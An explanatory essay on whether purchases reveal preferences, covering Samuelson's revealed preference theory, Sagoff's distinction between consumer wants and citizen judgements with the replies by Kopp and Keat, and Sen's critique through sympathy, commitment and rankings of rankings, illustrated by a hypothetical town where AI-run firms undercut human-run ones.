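# Consumer Preferences, Citizen Preferences and What Purchases Can Reveal

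## What does a purchase tell an economist about what someone prefers?

Economists usually infer what people want from what they buy. In this method, called revealed preference, an economist attributes a preference to someone because she chose one option when another was available and affordable. Votes, public argument and considered opinion are also evidence of what people want, but they often conflict with purchases, since people buy things whose combined effects they would vote against. The philosopher Mark Sagoff explains the conflict by distinguishing what people want as consumers from what they judge right as citizens. The economist Amartya Sen denied that choice reveals preference in the way the theory requires.

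Suppose a town has older firms, where people decide what to stock, whom to hire and what to charge, and newer firms, where AI systems make those decisions, regardless of who owns the shares. The newer firms charge less. Shoppers switch to them, each for ordinary household reasons, and after some years the last human-run firm closes. Someone concludes from the sales figures that people wanted this outcome, because nobody forced them to switch.

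The case concerns who runs the firm, not who or what makes the product. An AI-made good is one that AI mostly produced, and a human-run firm can sell such goods, as when a publisher sells guidebooks that a language model wrote. A bakery chain in which an AI system picks the sites, sets the prices and hires the bakers is an AI-run firm, even if the bakers shape every loaf by hand. So a shopper could object to AI-run firms but not to AI-made goods, or the reverse. The two bakeries on her street could also sell the same loaf, and she might not know which one has a human manager.

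### Samuelson's theory

Nineteenth-century economists explained purchases by utility, which they thought of as an amount of pleasure or satisfaction. Sugden (1991) recounts in the survey *Rational Choice* that William Stanley Jevons supposed every pleasure and pain could be reduced to this single dimension, and that people want as much utility as they can get. By the 1930s economists had begun to find this psychology embarrassing. The explanation was also nearly circular, because economists would say that a shopper bought fish because it gave her more utility, then cite the purchase as evidence that it did.

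In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting from prices and the quantities people buy at them, which anyone can observe. He compared bundles of goods. Barten and Bohm (2014), in *Consumer Theory*, describe a bundle as a list of the quantities of each commodity. If a shopper takes bundle $x$ when she could have afforded bundle $y$, she reveals a preference for $x$ over $y$. Samuelson also required choices to be minimally consistent, a condition economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) state it in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, a shopper who has revealed a preference for $x$ over $y$ should not reveal a preference for $y$ over $x$ on another occasion.

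To put this in symbols, write $p$ for the list of prices and $p \cdot x$ for the total cost of $x$, which is each quantity times its price, added up. Suppose she buys $x$ at prices $p$ and a different bundle $y$ at prices $p'$. The weak axiom is then

$$p \cdot x \ge p \cdot y \quad \Rightarrow \quad p' \cdot x > p' \cdot y.$$

If a shopper bought bundle $x$ on a day when she could have afforded bundle $y$, then on the day she bought $y$, bundle $x$ must have cost more than she spent.

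Here is a shopper who breaks the rule. Bundle A is 4 loaves of bread and 2 fish, and bundle B is 2 loaves and 3 fish.

| Visit | Price of bread | Price of fish | Cost of A | Cost of B | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 | A |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 12 | 14 | B |

On the first visit the two bundles cost the same, so she could have bought B, but she took A. On the second visit bread was cheaper, and she took B for 14 even though A cost only 12. Her choices violate the axiom, which allows her to take B on the second visit only if A costs more than 14.

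Her choices are inconsistent even if she was indifferent on the first visit, when A and B cost the same, and tossed a coin. On the second visit, she could have bought A and two extra loaves with her 14, for a total of six loaves and two fish. If she likes A at least as much as B, and prefers more bread to less, she should have chosen that bundle over B.

The two purchases may not conflict, though. Perhaps she had guests on the second visit and they all ate fish. Comparing the visits assumes that her tastes stayed the same, and nothing in the two receipts confirms that they did. This was the main objection of Murray Rothbard, an economist of the Austrian school. He spoke instead of "demonstrated" preference, which a person shows in a single act at a single moment. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026) follows him and includes no axiom linking one moment to the next. This position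 is safe, but it rules out predicting anything from a receipt.

Economists who do assume constant tastes can learn much more from purchases. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker extended the test to longer chains of choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that a finite record of purchases fits a shopper who maximises a single well-behaved utility function if and only if it contains no such cycle with a strict preference. "Utility" here means only a number attached to each bundle, higher for bundles the shopper likes better.

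Afriat's result shows only that some utility function would produce the observed purchases. It doesn't show that the shopper uses one to choose, and many different functions may fit the same purchases. The result also rules out no purchases unless the economist assumes something about her preferences. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, any set of purchases is compatible with a person who is indifferent between all bundles. To exclude that possibility, the economist has to bring in an assumption from outside the data, such as "more is better", which is hardly controversial for bread and fish.

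### Definition, evidence and justification

So far the theory concerns patterns in purchases. People who appeal to it often use it in one of three rather different ways, and the sentence "this is what people wanted" can express any of them.

Some define preferring $x$ to $y$ as choosing $x$ when $y$ is available, so there is no further fact about the shopper's mind that a purchase could misrepresent. The statistician Leonard Savage took this view in his theory of decision. According to Sugden, when Savage said that a person prefers one act to another, he meant that the person would choose it if those two were the only options. Samuelson's position is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads his 1938 call to "start anew" as a proposal to drop mental states altogether, and adds that economists have largely not followed him. *Not a behaviorist*, a study of his Harvard years, calls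 that picture of the young Samuelson misleading and says that by about mid-1938 he had settled on a theory that kept utility as a ranking of options.

Whoever is right about Samuelson, the definition is of little use to someone arguing from sales figures. If "people preferred the AI-run firms" means only that people bought from them, it adds nothing to the figures. Osmani notes in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* that consistency on this approach is a property of the choices alone, without reference to any motive behind them. We therefore can't use the definition to explain why people bought from those firms.

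The more common view treats preference as something the shopper has, and the purchase as evidence of it. Most of us reason about one another this way, and in many cases it works. A man who buys rye bread every week for ten years, with white bread beside it at the same price, very probably likes rye. But *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a formal proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot learn both what an agent prefers and how rational the agent is from behaviour alone, unless the observer makes normative assumptions. If someone buys the more expensive of two identical loaves, for example, the receipt doesn't show whether they enjoy paying more or misread the label.

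Beliefs raise a similar difficulty. The philosopher Guala argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on belief, rather than patterns of behaviour or mental states, so what a person is disposed to choose varies with what she thinks the options are. If that is right, a shopper who doesn't know that an AI system runs the bakery shows at most that she likes cheap bread, and reveals nothing about her attitude to AI-run bakeries.

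A shopper may also have no settled preference for her purchase to reveal. Sugden imagines Jane, who must choose between £10 for certain and a gamble that pays £15,000 if a fair coin lands heads ten times running, a chance of 1 in 1,024. She wants the large sum very much, but the chance is tiny, and she can't decide how to weigh one against the other. This isn't indifference. If the certain sum rises to £10.01, she still can't decide, though she easily chooses £10.01 over £10. If she were indifferent between the gamble and each sum, she would also be indifferent between the two sums. If forced to choose, she will pick something, perhaps because of how someone described the options. Sugden concludes that choices reveal preferences only if preferences are complete, meaning that the person can rank every pair of options. A shopper weighing a small saving on bread against the survival of a firm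 she vaguely approves of may be in much the same state as Jane, even if she looks decided to other shoppers.

An economist who knows that buyers were informed, and who watches them choose repeatedly as prices change, can still learn a lot from their purchases about how they rank the goods on sale.

The remaining use is justification, the argument that people are better off with what they chose, or at least have no complaint about it. This use is as old as the theory. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson's goal was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. This is possible under the right conditions. If she can still afford her old bundle after the change and freely picks another, she presumably isn't worse off by her own standards. But inferring well-being from choice needs its own support. *The economics of malnutrition* (2022)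 considers repeated food choices and finds that the assumptions needed for them to reflect well-being may or may not hold. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, suspects that the word "preference" itself causes trouble here. He distinguishes a sense closely tied to choice from one closely tied to welfare, and blames welfare economists for conflating them.

*Empirical Welfare Economics* (Chambers and Echenique, 2021) examines when an economist who has only people's past choices can call an allocation of goods efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Its main result is a test of whether the allocation is efficient for *some* set of utilities consistent with those choices. An allocation can therefore pass because the data are too limited to rule it out. Calling an allocation efficient also doesn't mean approving of it, since one that gives nearly everything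 to one person may be efficient.

The man with the sales figures offers the purchases as a reason to regard the closure of the human-run firms as acceptable, or at least as something the townspeople are in no position to regret. He isn't trying to define "prefer" or explain the psychology of bread buyers. His argument requires him to infer, from each shopper's choice between baskets, a verdict on the economy that all those choices together produced.

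### What was in the budget set

The difficulty with that step is already visible in Samuelson's notation. A shopper with an amount $m$ to spend faces a budget set, which is every bundle $y$ with $p \cdot y \le m$. Each bundle is a list of quantities for her to consume. Buying $x$ can reveal that she prefers it to $y$ only if she could have bought $y$.

Economists can define goods quite narrowly. Barten and Bohm let the description of a commodity include its physical characteristics and location, among other things, so "a loaf from a human-run bakery" and "a loaf from an AI-run bakery" can count as separate goods with separate prices. If the first costs 3 and the second 2, an informed shopper who buys the second reveals that she would rather have that loaf and keep the difference of 1. A defender of the sales figures can fairly cite her choice as information about AI-run firms.

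But the list doesn't include "an economy in which people run the firms", because she can't buy one at a shop. Which firms are still open in five years depends on what thousands of other people buy, and she faces almost exactly the same prospect whichever loaf she takes home. (A very rich resident could buy the last bakery and run it at a loss. For her, its survival would be a good with a price, and we could learn something from her refusal to pay. Most shoppers never have that option.) A purchase can reveal a preference against an alternative only if the shopper could have chosen that alternative, so no number of purchases like these can reveal a preference against an economy with human-run firms.

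### Four terms for what the price leaves out

Economists have a standard vocabulary for the gap between what a buyer pays for and what follows from the purchase.

*Willingness to pay* is the most money a person would give up to get something. If a shopper buys a loaf of bread for $2 but would have paid up to $5, her willingness to pay is $5. Her purchase shows only that it is at least $2.

An *externality* is an effect of a transaction on people outside it that the price does not reflect. When a bakery's lorries wake the street at four in the morning, the neighbours lose sleep, and the price of bread does not reflect that loss. If residents value having people in charge of the town's firms, apart from what the firms sell, then a purchase that helps to close one of those firms also harms neighbours who bought nothing.

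A *public good* benefits everyone once it exists, whether or not they paid for it. A flood barrier, for example, protects every house behind it, including those of people who paid nothing towards it.

*Free riding* is leaving others to pay for a public good that one also wants. The householder free rides if he wants the barrier but keeps his money and trusts his neighbours to build it. A shopper does the same if she wants the human-run bakery to survive but buys from the AI-run one, hoping that other customers will keep the human-run one open. An economist can't tell from her receipt whether she is free riding or doesn't care if the human-run bakery closes.

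## How does Sagoff separate what people want as consumers from what they judge right as citizens?

A resident of the bakery town may buy bread from the AI-run shop on Saturday and vote the next week for a rule that keeps human-run bakeries open. On Sagoff's account, she need not be confused, because she shops as a consumer and votes as a citizen. Sagoff used this distinction in *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981) to explain why a few officials had enraged a room of frightened parents.

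### The waste site at Lewiston

The federal government had buried radioactive waste from the Manhattan Project in Lewiston, a well-to-do community near Buffalo, New York. Residents said that southerly winds blew radon gas through the town. At a conference Sagoff attended, parents described their terror on learning that local children had leukaemia. Officials from the state and local companies replied that the fears were groundless, because smokers run greater risks than people who live near a disposal site. One speaker suggested that residents who knew the facts and could decide in a free market would choose to live near the waste. He later told Sagoff that the residents were "neurotic" because they refused to act on their own interests.

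The speaker may have been right about the risk, and Sagoff doesn't argue otherwise. But the parents wanted to know why they had to bear these dangers, and whether anyone could justify the sacrifice, even if it served interests other than their own. He instead offered them a guess about what they would accept in a market.

Sagoff found the same approach in the economics textbooks of the time. On this view, society has an environmental problem only when it allocates some resource inefficiently or unfairly, and an efficient allocation gives the resource to whoever would pay most for it. Building houses in a valley is efficient if people would pay more for the valley with houses, minus the cost of building, than for the valley left alone. Cost-benefit analysis applies this idea to policy. The analyst adds up what everyone affected would pay for a rule's benefits and compares the total with the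 costs. In February 1981 President Reagan ordered federal agencies to support every major new regulation with such an analysis.

Sagoff begins his objection with his own behaviour, asking whether he would vote for the sort of things he shops for and finding that he wouldn't. He fixed a couple of traffic tickets and saved fifty dollars, then helped to vote the corrupt judge out of office. He speeds, but wants the police to enforce the speed limit. He buys drinks in disposable bottles because returnables are a nuisance, yet urges his state senator to outlaw disposables. He loves his car and hates the bus, but votes for candidates who promise to tax petrol to pay for public transport. The car has an "Ecology Now" sticker and leaks oil wherever he parks it. He also applauds the Endangered Species Act, although he has "no earthly use" for the Colorado squawfish.

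The items on this list are not all alike. Fixing a ticket looks like ordinary hypocrisy. His concern for the squawfish doesn't conflict with his shopping, but his shopping never expresses it. The bottles and the petrol tax are the interesting cases, though free riding could also explain them, since a free rider would use disposables while hoping that a law would stop everybody. Sagoff's own explanation is that he acts in two roles, pursuing what he wants for himself as a consumer and what he thinks "right or best for the community" as a citizen. He adds that he has contempt for his consumer interests, although he acts on them.

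Others had drawn similar distinctions. Rousseau held in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a citizen voting on a law should ask whether it accords with the general will, which aims at the common good, and that a voter on the losing side was mistaken. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow used "tastes" for a person's ranking of social states by her own consumption, and "values" for her ranking once she adds her standards of fairness. John Harsanyi, another economist, used "ethical preferences" to mean those a person has when she makes herself judge impartially. Sagoff quotes Stephen Marglin, who wrote in 1963 that the economic man and the citizen are "for all intents and purposes two different individuals". Marglin noticed the awkward consequence that, if the two sets of preferences conflict, someone could argue on welfare grounds for following what people buy rather than what they support in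 politics.

### The students and the ski resort

The best-known illustration comes from *The Economy of the Earth*, which Sagoff published in 1988. It opens *The Allocation and Distribution of Resources* (2007), a chapter in the book's second edition. In a course on environmental ethics, Sagoff had students read a Supreme Court opinion about Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada that the US Forest Service had decided to lease to Walt Disney Enterprises. Disney planned a $35 million complex of motels, restaurants, swimming pools and ski lifts for 14,000 visitors a day, and the state proposed a new 20-mile highway to reach it. Sagoff asked who had visited the valley, or would visit it as long as it remained undeveloped. About six students raised their hands. One student said there were too many mosquitoes, and another said there were no movies.

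He then asked who would visit the resort. Keat (1994) recounts in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* that many of the students said enthusiastically that they would. When Sagoff asked whether the government should permit the development, almost all said no and called the plan loathsome. He concluded that what they wanted for themselves conflicted with what they thought the nation should do. Nobody built the resort. Congress made the valley part of Sequoia National Park, according to *Mineral King*, a page from D23, Disney's official fan club.

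A show of hands in a philosophy class is weak evidence about people in general, especially when the students had just read a case that environmentalists brought. The students were also only stating an intention to ski, and none had bought a lift ticket. Their two answers may not conflict, because a student can hope that nobody builds the resort and still intend to ski there if somebody does.

### Why a judgement has no price

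Most of Sagoff's argument concerns the difference between a want and a judgement, and doesn't depend on how often people behave like his students. He takes this distinction from Kant, in whose view a person is a judge of values and "not a mere haver of wants".

Suppose a woman wants pens with blue ink. She is the best authority on that, so it makes no sense to tell her she is mistaken. The price she would pay is a reasonable measure of how much she wants them. Now suppose she thinks the state should not let a company bury waste near a school. Her neighbours can dispute that claim and ask for her reasons, and if they prove the waste is harmless, she may have to withdraw it. The amount she would pay to stop the burial depends on how strongly she feels and how much money she has, and has no bearing on whether she is right.

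Sagoff argues that people's willingness to pay for a belief doesn't show that it is right. No amount of money will make three the square root of six. Some people would pay for racial segregation, but he thinks their willingness reflects badly on them and does nothing to justify segregation. He applies the same argument to economists, who give reasons for their belief that policy should be efficient. None of them proposes to settle the matter by finding out how much economists would pay for efficiency. Sagoff asks why workers and environmentalists should have to put a price on their beliefs when economists may argue for theirs.

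An analyst can reply that she uses willingness to pay only to summarise how a policy affects people, not to test whether their judgements are true. But then she should leave moral judgements out of her total rather than price them.

In *The Economy of the Earth* Sagoff calls the error a category mistake, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for treating something as one kind of thing when it belongs to another. Ryle's example is a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. As Keat reports it, Sagoff compares the error to a court that asks the jurors before the trial which verdict they would prefer, and then works out which verdict has the greater net benefit. He also imagines officials using the same method to decide whether schools should teach creationism, or whether the Vietnam War was justified. For the war example he cites a real case,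 a 1971 article in which four economists estimated what demonstrators against the war were willing to pay.

The comparison with a jury also helps answer an objection to Sagoff's alternative, legislative debate followed by a vote. The objection is that counting votes no more proves a claim than counting dollars does. Jurors vote too, but they hear the evidence first, and each votes on whether the defendant is guilty, which is the question the court has to decide.

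Keat accepts the charge of a category mistake but narrows it. Some people who refuse to put a price on a clean river mean that polluting it is wrong, and an analyst who records this as a preference has misunderstood them. Others mean that the river's beauty matters to their own lives in a way that money can't match, much as someone might refuse to price a friendship. They are talking about their own well-being rather than judging what is right, so the analyst doesn't make a category mistake by treating their view as a preference. Her mistake, if she makes one, is to assume that everything good for a person has a money equivalent.

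Two court cases illustrate the argument. In 1977 the US Secretary of Labor cut the permitted exposure to benzene, which causes cancer, from ten parts per million to one. The oil industry argued that the benefits to workers did not equal the costs, and Sagoff concedes that much evidence supported this. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against the new limit. A year later, in a case about cotton dust in textile mills, it ruled five to three that such rules did not need a cost-benefit analysis, because Congress had already decided how to balance costs and benefits when it chose to protect workers as far as was feasible. Sagoff regards that choice as a citizens' judgement about how to treat workers. He still accepts cost-effectiveness analysis, which looks for the cheapest way to reach a goal the legislature has chosen, and he is content for markets to settle how many yo-yos a country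 makes.

### Kopp's objection

In May 1993, Raymond Kopp, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, argued that Sagoff had misunderstood what economists mean by a preference. Kopp says he prefers coffee to tea and also has preferences about how he and society behave. A student who opposes the ski resort ranks a society without it above a society with it, and an economist can include that preference in the same ranking as her taste in drinks. Arrow had already allowed for this when he let each person order social states "by whatever standards he deems relevant". On this view, there is no need for two sets of preferences.

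Kopp adds that people trade their principles against other things, and stop following a principle when it would mean giving up too much. He gives to charity because he thinks he should, but gives less in hard times, when large donations would leave him unable to provide for his children.

Kopp was answering an essay, addressed to the new Clinton administration, in which Sagoff put a dilemma to economists. If they include moral commitments in their measure of welfare, it no longer measures welfare, because a person who wants to protect whales may expect no benefit from protecting them. If they exclude these commitments, they ignore much of what people say about public policy. Kopp chose to include them. He says people who act on their ethical preferences are better off for doing so, or would feel worse if they did otherwise. He applies this even to Richard Dudgeon, a character in Shaw's play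 *The Devil's Disciple* who is ready to hang in another man's place and says he had no motive and no interest. According to Kopp, Dudgeon chose what he preferred, for his own benefit. Sen had used the same character to illustrate commitment, which is acting on a principle even when doing so makes one worse off.

Kopp's reading of Dudgeon is hard to accept. If a man benefits from his hanging simply because he chose it, then "benefit" no longer describes how well his life is going.

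In *At the Monument to General Meade* (2000), Sagoff illustrated this point with a seminar he taught near the Gettysburg battlefield. The National Park Service had proposed a $40 million visitor centre there, with restaurants and gift shops. To provoke the class, Sagoff said that the Service should auction the battlefield to the highest bidder. A student objected that the Service ought to honour the soldiers. Sagoff replied that economists could count her objection by using contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for a policy, and adding her answer to the benefits of preserving the site. Annoyed, she answered that she had said what she thought society should do, not what would make her better off.

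Sagoff argues that "Society ought to do this, and I will contribute" does not imply "I will benefit". If economists wanted to measure benefits, he says, they should ask survey respondents to set aside right and wrong and price only the personal satisfaction they expect. The surveys don't do that, and he cites studies in which moral considerations strongly influenced the answers. Economists who call those answers "benefits" make the link between payment and welfare true by definition.

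One of Sagoff's students suggested a better defence of the economists: drop the talk of welfare. A preference could then count whether it came from self-interest or moral judgement, and policymakers would still learn something useful. Sagoff replies that this leaves no reason for society to satisfy preferences at all. He imagines a visitor who wants the Park Service to rebuild a Stuckey's restaurant on the spot where General Longstreet attacked, because the visitor thinks Longstreet may have eaten there. If only willingness to pay matters, this visitor's opinion counts as much as a historian's, and more if he is richer.

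Kopp suspects that this view is paternalistic, because if people's own choices don't determine how much each good thing counts, somebody else must decide for them. Sagoff answers that people should be as free as possible to pursue their own preferences, and that he denies only that government should aim to satisfy them. This answers the charge for private purchases, but not for someone who loses the vote and has to live under other people's judgement of what is right.

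Kopp is right that people compare moral aims with private ones when they decide how much to give, and that a single ranking can describe the result. But his charity example also shows the limits of such a ranking. When he gives less in a bad year, he hasn't changed his mind about whether the cause is good. An observer who saw only the smaller cheque couldn't tell whether he had.

### Keat's objection

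Keat shares Sagoff's dislike of cost-benefit analysis but thinks Sagoff misidentifies the conflict. He argues that Americans value nature and also value consumption, because they believe a good society gives everyone plenty of opportunity to buy and enjoy things. They hold this belief as citizens, since it is about how everyone should live. Because Americans, in Keat's words, "value both as both", the conflict is between two values that the same citizens share.

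He suggests a small change to the experiment. Suppose Sagoff had asked his students to consider how much other people would enjoy the resort, as well as whether they would go themselves. A student who then favoured the resort would have been just as public-spirited as one who opposed it. Students might still have voted no, but they would have had to weigh one public good against another. In Sagoff's version, the case for the resort rests on the students' own pleasure, which makes it look selfish.

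A citizen who wants cheap bread for poor families has a citizen preference, and it may favour the AI-run bakery. We therefore can't predict which side someone will take just from knowing that she is judging as a citizen.

Keat also doubts that Sagoff has explained what makes such judgements open to argument. In the 1988 book, Sagoff describes rational debate by the virtues of its participants, such as tolerance and a willingness to listen. Keat replies that people can listen politely without making progress unless some considerations count for or against a conclusion. Courts, for example, have rules of evidence, and scientists choose between theories by criteria such as predictive power and simplicity, even though they have no formula for balancing them. Sagoff could accept this and keep his main claim, which requires that judgements can be supported or challenged with reasons, but does not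 require a particular theory of what those reasons are.

Sagoff's later article moves partway towards Keat's position. Sagoff writes that the Park Service has a duty to respect hallowed ground at Gettysburg and, within that duty, must also provide for visitors' basic needs. Similarly, an agency that fights pollution as a moral wrong must still let the economy prosper. He suggests that it reduce pollution until further cuts would sharply raise unemployment and inflation. He calls clean air and economic growth two "intrinsically valuable but competing goals", which is close to saying that citizens value both.

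### Public-spirited shoppers and selfish voters

People can also act as citizens when they spend money and as consumers when they vote. Some shoppers pay extra for coffee because they think the growers deserve a fair price, while some homeowners vote against new housing because it would lower the value of their own. Sagoff himself mentions people who pay dues to the World Wildlife Fund to save species they never expect to see.

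These cases show that purchases aren't always selfish and votes aren't always high-minded. Sagoff can reply that his distinction depends on what a person is trying to do, so the homeowner votes as a consumer and the coffee drinker buys partly as a citizen. This reply keeps the distinction intact but makes it harder to use as evidence, because receipts and ballots don't record which role the person was in. An economist who wants to know has to ask for the person's reasons.

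### What Sagoff changed

In 1981 Sagoff quoted Marglin's two preference maps with apparent sympathy. By the time of the essay that Kopp answered, he was mocking economists who spoke of "public citizen" and "private citizen" preferences, which he saw as a ploy to preserve the belief that preferences explain everything we do. So he says much less about divided selves in his 2000 article. Its subtitle is about the difference between beliefs and benefits, and its argument would apply even to someone whose shopping and voting agreed perfectly.

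Sagoff had said in 1981 that pricing was wrong for moral questions, but in 2000 he broadened his criticism and argued that willingness to pay has no clear connection with well-being at all. He cited studies in which people with higher incomes were no happier once they had met their basic needs. This is the weakest part of his later work because, even if those studies are right, comparing rich and poor people doesn't show whether a particular purchase leaves its buyer better off. The abstract of Sagoff (2004), *Price, Principle, and the Environment*, goes further and claims that satisfying preferences has no relation to any good. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he also told environmentalists that the economic case for protecting nature was flimsy, although many of them had welcomed the large sums that surveys attached to it.

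O'Neill's review of the 2008 second edition of *The Economy of the Earth*, which has the same title as the book, reports that Sagoff kept two of the early chapters and that most of the rest was new. Sagoff still attacked the pricing of citizens' judgements, but he now combined this with a much warmer view of markets, which he took from Friedrich Hayek and other Austrian economists. On this view, prices help people to coordinate because they carry information about supply and demand that no single person has, but they do not measure what anything is worth. Citizens decide through politics what they value together, and write it into law.

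O'Neill agrees with Sagoff about citizens' judgements but not about markets. He argues that some of the knowledge that matters to an economy is scientific, and prices don't convey it. Market prices respond to small, short-term changes, while greenhouse gases build up over decades. This is a good objection to relying on prices for climate policy, but it doesn't challenge what Sagoff's new position implies about purchases. If prices only coordinate, the AI-run bakery's low price and high sales show that it supplies bread cheaply, but they don't measure what the town thinks of AI-run firms.

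### If each person has only one ranking

Suppose Kopp is right, and a student who took part in the Mineral King discussion has a single ranking of everything she cares about. She likes best a world in which nobody builds the resort. Next comes a world with the resort in which she skis there, and last a world with the resort in which she stays at home:

$$\text{no resort} \succ \text{resort, and she skis} \succ \text{resort, and she stays at home}.$$

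She would vote against the resort if given a vote beforehand, but if Disney builds it, she buys a lift ticket because she can then choose only between the last two options in her ranking. Both choices fit the same ranking, so explaining them doesn't require Marglin's "two different individuals" or the assumption that consumers and citizens must want different things.

The distinction between wants and judgements still holds. The student may put "no resort" first because she dislikes crowds, or because she thinks the country has a duty to leave some wilderness alone. Her ranking is the same either way, and perhaps the sum she would pay is too. But other people can only take a dislike of crowds into account, whereas they can ask her why she believes in a duty, and either side may persuade the other.

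## Why did Sen deny that choice reveals preference?

A single ranking can explain why a student might vote against a ski resort and then buy a lift ticket there. But the economist Amartya Sen thought his colleagues were wrong to use the same ranking to describe what a person chose, measure how well off she was, and sum up what she thought ought to happen. He argued that these can differ, and that someone who sees only her choices can't tell which of them those choices reveal.

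Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected to treating choices as the only evidence of preference, though he never denied that they are evidence. People who study animals have little else to go on, he remarked, but human beings can talk. He also thought economists had the order of explanation backwards. According to Cudd's *Commitment as Motivation*, he argued that the weak axiom of revealed preference seems reasonable only because we already assume that the shopper has preferences in her head. Reversing an earlier choice is odd only if we expect those preferences to last.

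### Two prisoners who keep quiet

Sen's main example in 1973 was the prisoner's dilemma. A prosecutor holds two men who committed a serious crime together, but he can prove only a minor one. He questions them separately. If both confess, each serves ten years. If neither does, each serves two years for the minor crime. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves twenty years. Each cell in the table gives the first prisoner's sentence in years, then his partner's.

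| | Partner keeps quiet | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner keeps quiet** | 2, 2 | 20, 0 |
| **First prisoner confesses** | 0, 20 | 10, 10 |

Suppose each man cares only about his own sentence. If his partner keeps quiet, confessing gets him freedom instead of two years. If his partner confesses, confessing gets him ten years instead of twenty. So each man confesses no matter what he expects the other to do, and they serve ten years each when they could have served two.

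Now suppose both keep quiet. The first prisoner expected his partner to stay silent and could have walked free by confessing. An economist who inferred his preferences from his choice would have to conclude that he prefers two years in prison to none.

Sen suggests that the prisoner may be following a rule of conduct, such as never informing on a partner. The rule determines what he does without changing how he ranks the sentences, so he would still rather be free than spend two years in prison. Because both men follow the rule, each gets a sentence he prefers to the one he would have received if both had acted on their rankings.

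A prisoner could also keep quiet for other reasons. If he cared only about his partner's sentence, he would keep quiet because doing so cuts that sentence from twenty years to two if the partner is silent, and from ten years to nothing if the partner confesses. Another prisoner might want to do whatever his partner does, and keep quiet because he trusts his partner to keep quiet too. The three men rank the four outcomes differently, but the prosecutor can't tell their rankings apart from their silence.

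More observations would help, but the economist would also need to know something about the prisoner's reasons. If someone offered the first prisoner a choice between two years in prison and freedom, with no partner involved, he would presumably take freedom. To reconcile that choice with his earlier one, the economist has to know that the prisoner has a rule about informing, which applied only to the earlier choice.

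This argument applies to both shops' sales in the bakery town. Some regular customers of the human-run bakery may follow a rule of buying from people they know, even though they like the other shop's bread better.

### Sympathy and commitment

The economist Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. He didn't think this was true of people in general. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, asked why economists had kept the assumption for a century, and found that some of them had made it true by definition. If a person counts as preferring whatever she chooses, she maximises her own utility whenever her choices are consistent, even if she gives away everything she owns. Sen called this "definitional egoism".

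He noticed the same habit outside economics. In his qualifying examination in English literature at Calcutta, candidates had to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and answer the question "Whom would you choose?"

Sen thought this approach assumed too little because it left out what we learn about people in other ways, such as by asking them. He thought it also assumed too much, since a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, and the chooser's own welfare may be only one of them.

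He distinguished sympathy from commitment to describe those other considerations. Suppose a woman hears that a government is torturing prisoners. If the news makes her ill, and she campaigns partly to stop feeling that way, she acts from sympathy. If she feels no worse off but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something about it, she acts from commitment. Sen defined commitment as choosing an act that one expects to be worse for oneself than another available act.

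Sen called action from sympathy "egoistic". If someone is pained by a neighbour's bad luck and helps him because his relief will also be hers, she is promoting her own welfare as well as his. She can also feel that pain without doing anything about it. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, distinguishes this contemplative kind of sympathy from the active kind, and argues that interpreters have often oversimplified the concept.

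Sen illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy says, "You choose," and is annoyed when the second takes the large apple. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second boy then asks why he is complaining, since he got the apple he would have chosen. If the first boy's offer had come from sympathy, he would have been glad to see his friend with the large apple. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken the small one out of politeness, against his own interest. Either motive would have led him to pick the small apple, so we couldn't have learned his motive from his choice alone.

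In later work Sen divided self-interest into three assumptions, which Osmani and Cudd both set out. The first is that a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption, the second is that her only goal is her own welfare, and the third is that she acts only on her own goals. A shopper who would be sad to see the baker lose his job violates the first assumption but may still satisfy the other two. Gary Becker and other economists built models of altruism around people like her. A shopper who pays extra for bread because she thinks it her duty, and gets nothing from it, violates the second. Whether anybody violates the third is a harder question, and Philip Pettit's objection depends on the answer.

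Commitment needn't be admirable. Cudd points out that people make sacrifices for a class, a trade or a clan, and that the cause may be bad.

Sen also conceded that commitment was unlikely to have much effect on what people buy for their own use, apart from unusual acts such as boycotting South African avocados. He thought it mattered far more for public goods and for how hard people work. If he was right, a bread receipt is fairly good evidence of what a household wants to eat, but we can't learn much about people's commitments from their receipts because those commitments seldom affect what they buy.

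### Rankings of rankings

Sen's best-known complaint in *Rational Fools* is that economists give a person one ranking and use it for everything. He proposed that a person can rank the same actions in several ways, and can also rank those rankings.

A resident choosing where to buy bread may rank the bakeries in more than one way. If she considers only her own household, she ranks the AI-run bakery first. She may rank the human-run bakery first once she includes her distress at what would happen to the baker. She may have a third ranking, based on what she thinks she ought to do, and wish she acted on it more often. That wish compares whole rankings with one another, so no single ranking of bakeries could express it. Smokers express a similar wish when they say they would prefer not to want cigarettes.

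This accounts for Sagoff's citizen without treating the citizen and the consumer as two people. Osmani reads Sen as saying that a rational person examines the preferences she happens to have and asks whether she would rather have others. Having done so, she might still buy the cheap loaf, for example because she decides that her loyalty to the old bakery was only nostalgia.

We can learn about a person's ranking of rankings mostly by asking, though choices can sometimes help. A man who hands his credit card to his wife before going to the shops has acted on his view of his own tastes. A resident who votes for a rule that will limit her own shopping may be doing something similar. Someone who saw only what they bought would miss this.

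### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further and attacked the consistency conditions. He called the idea that choices could be consistent or inconsistent in themselves "essentially confused". He argued that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims or the norms she follows.

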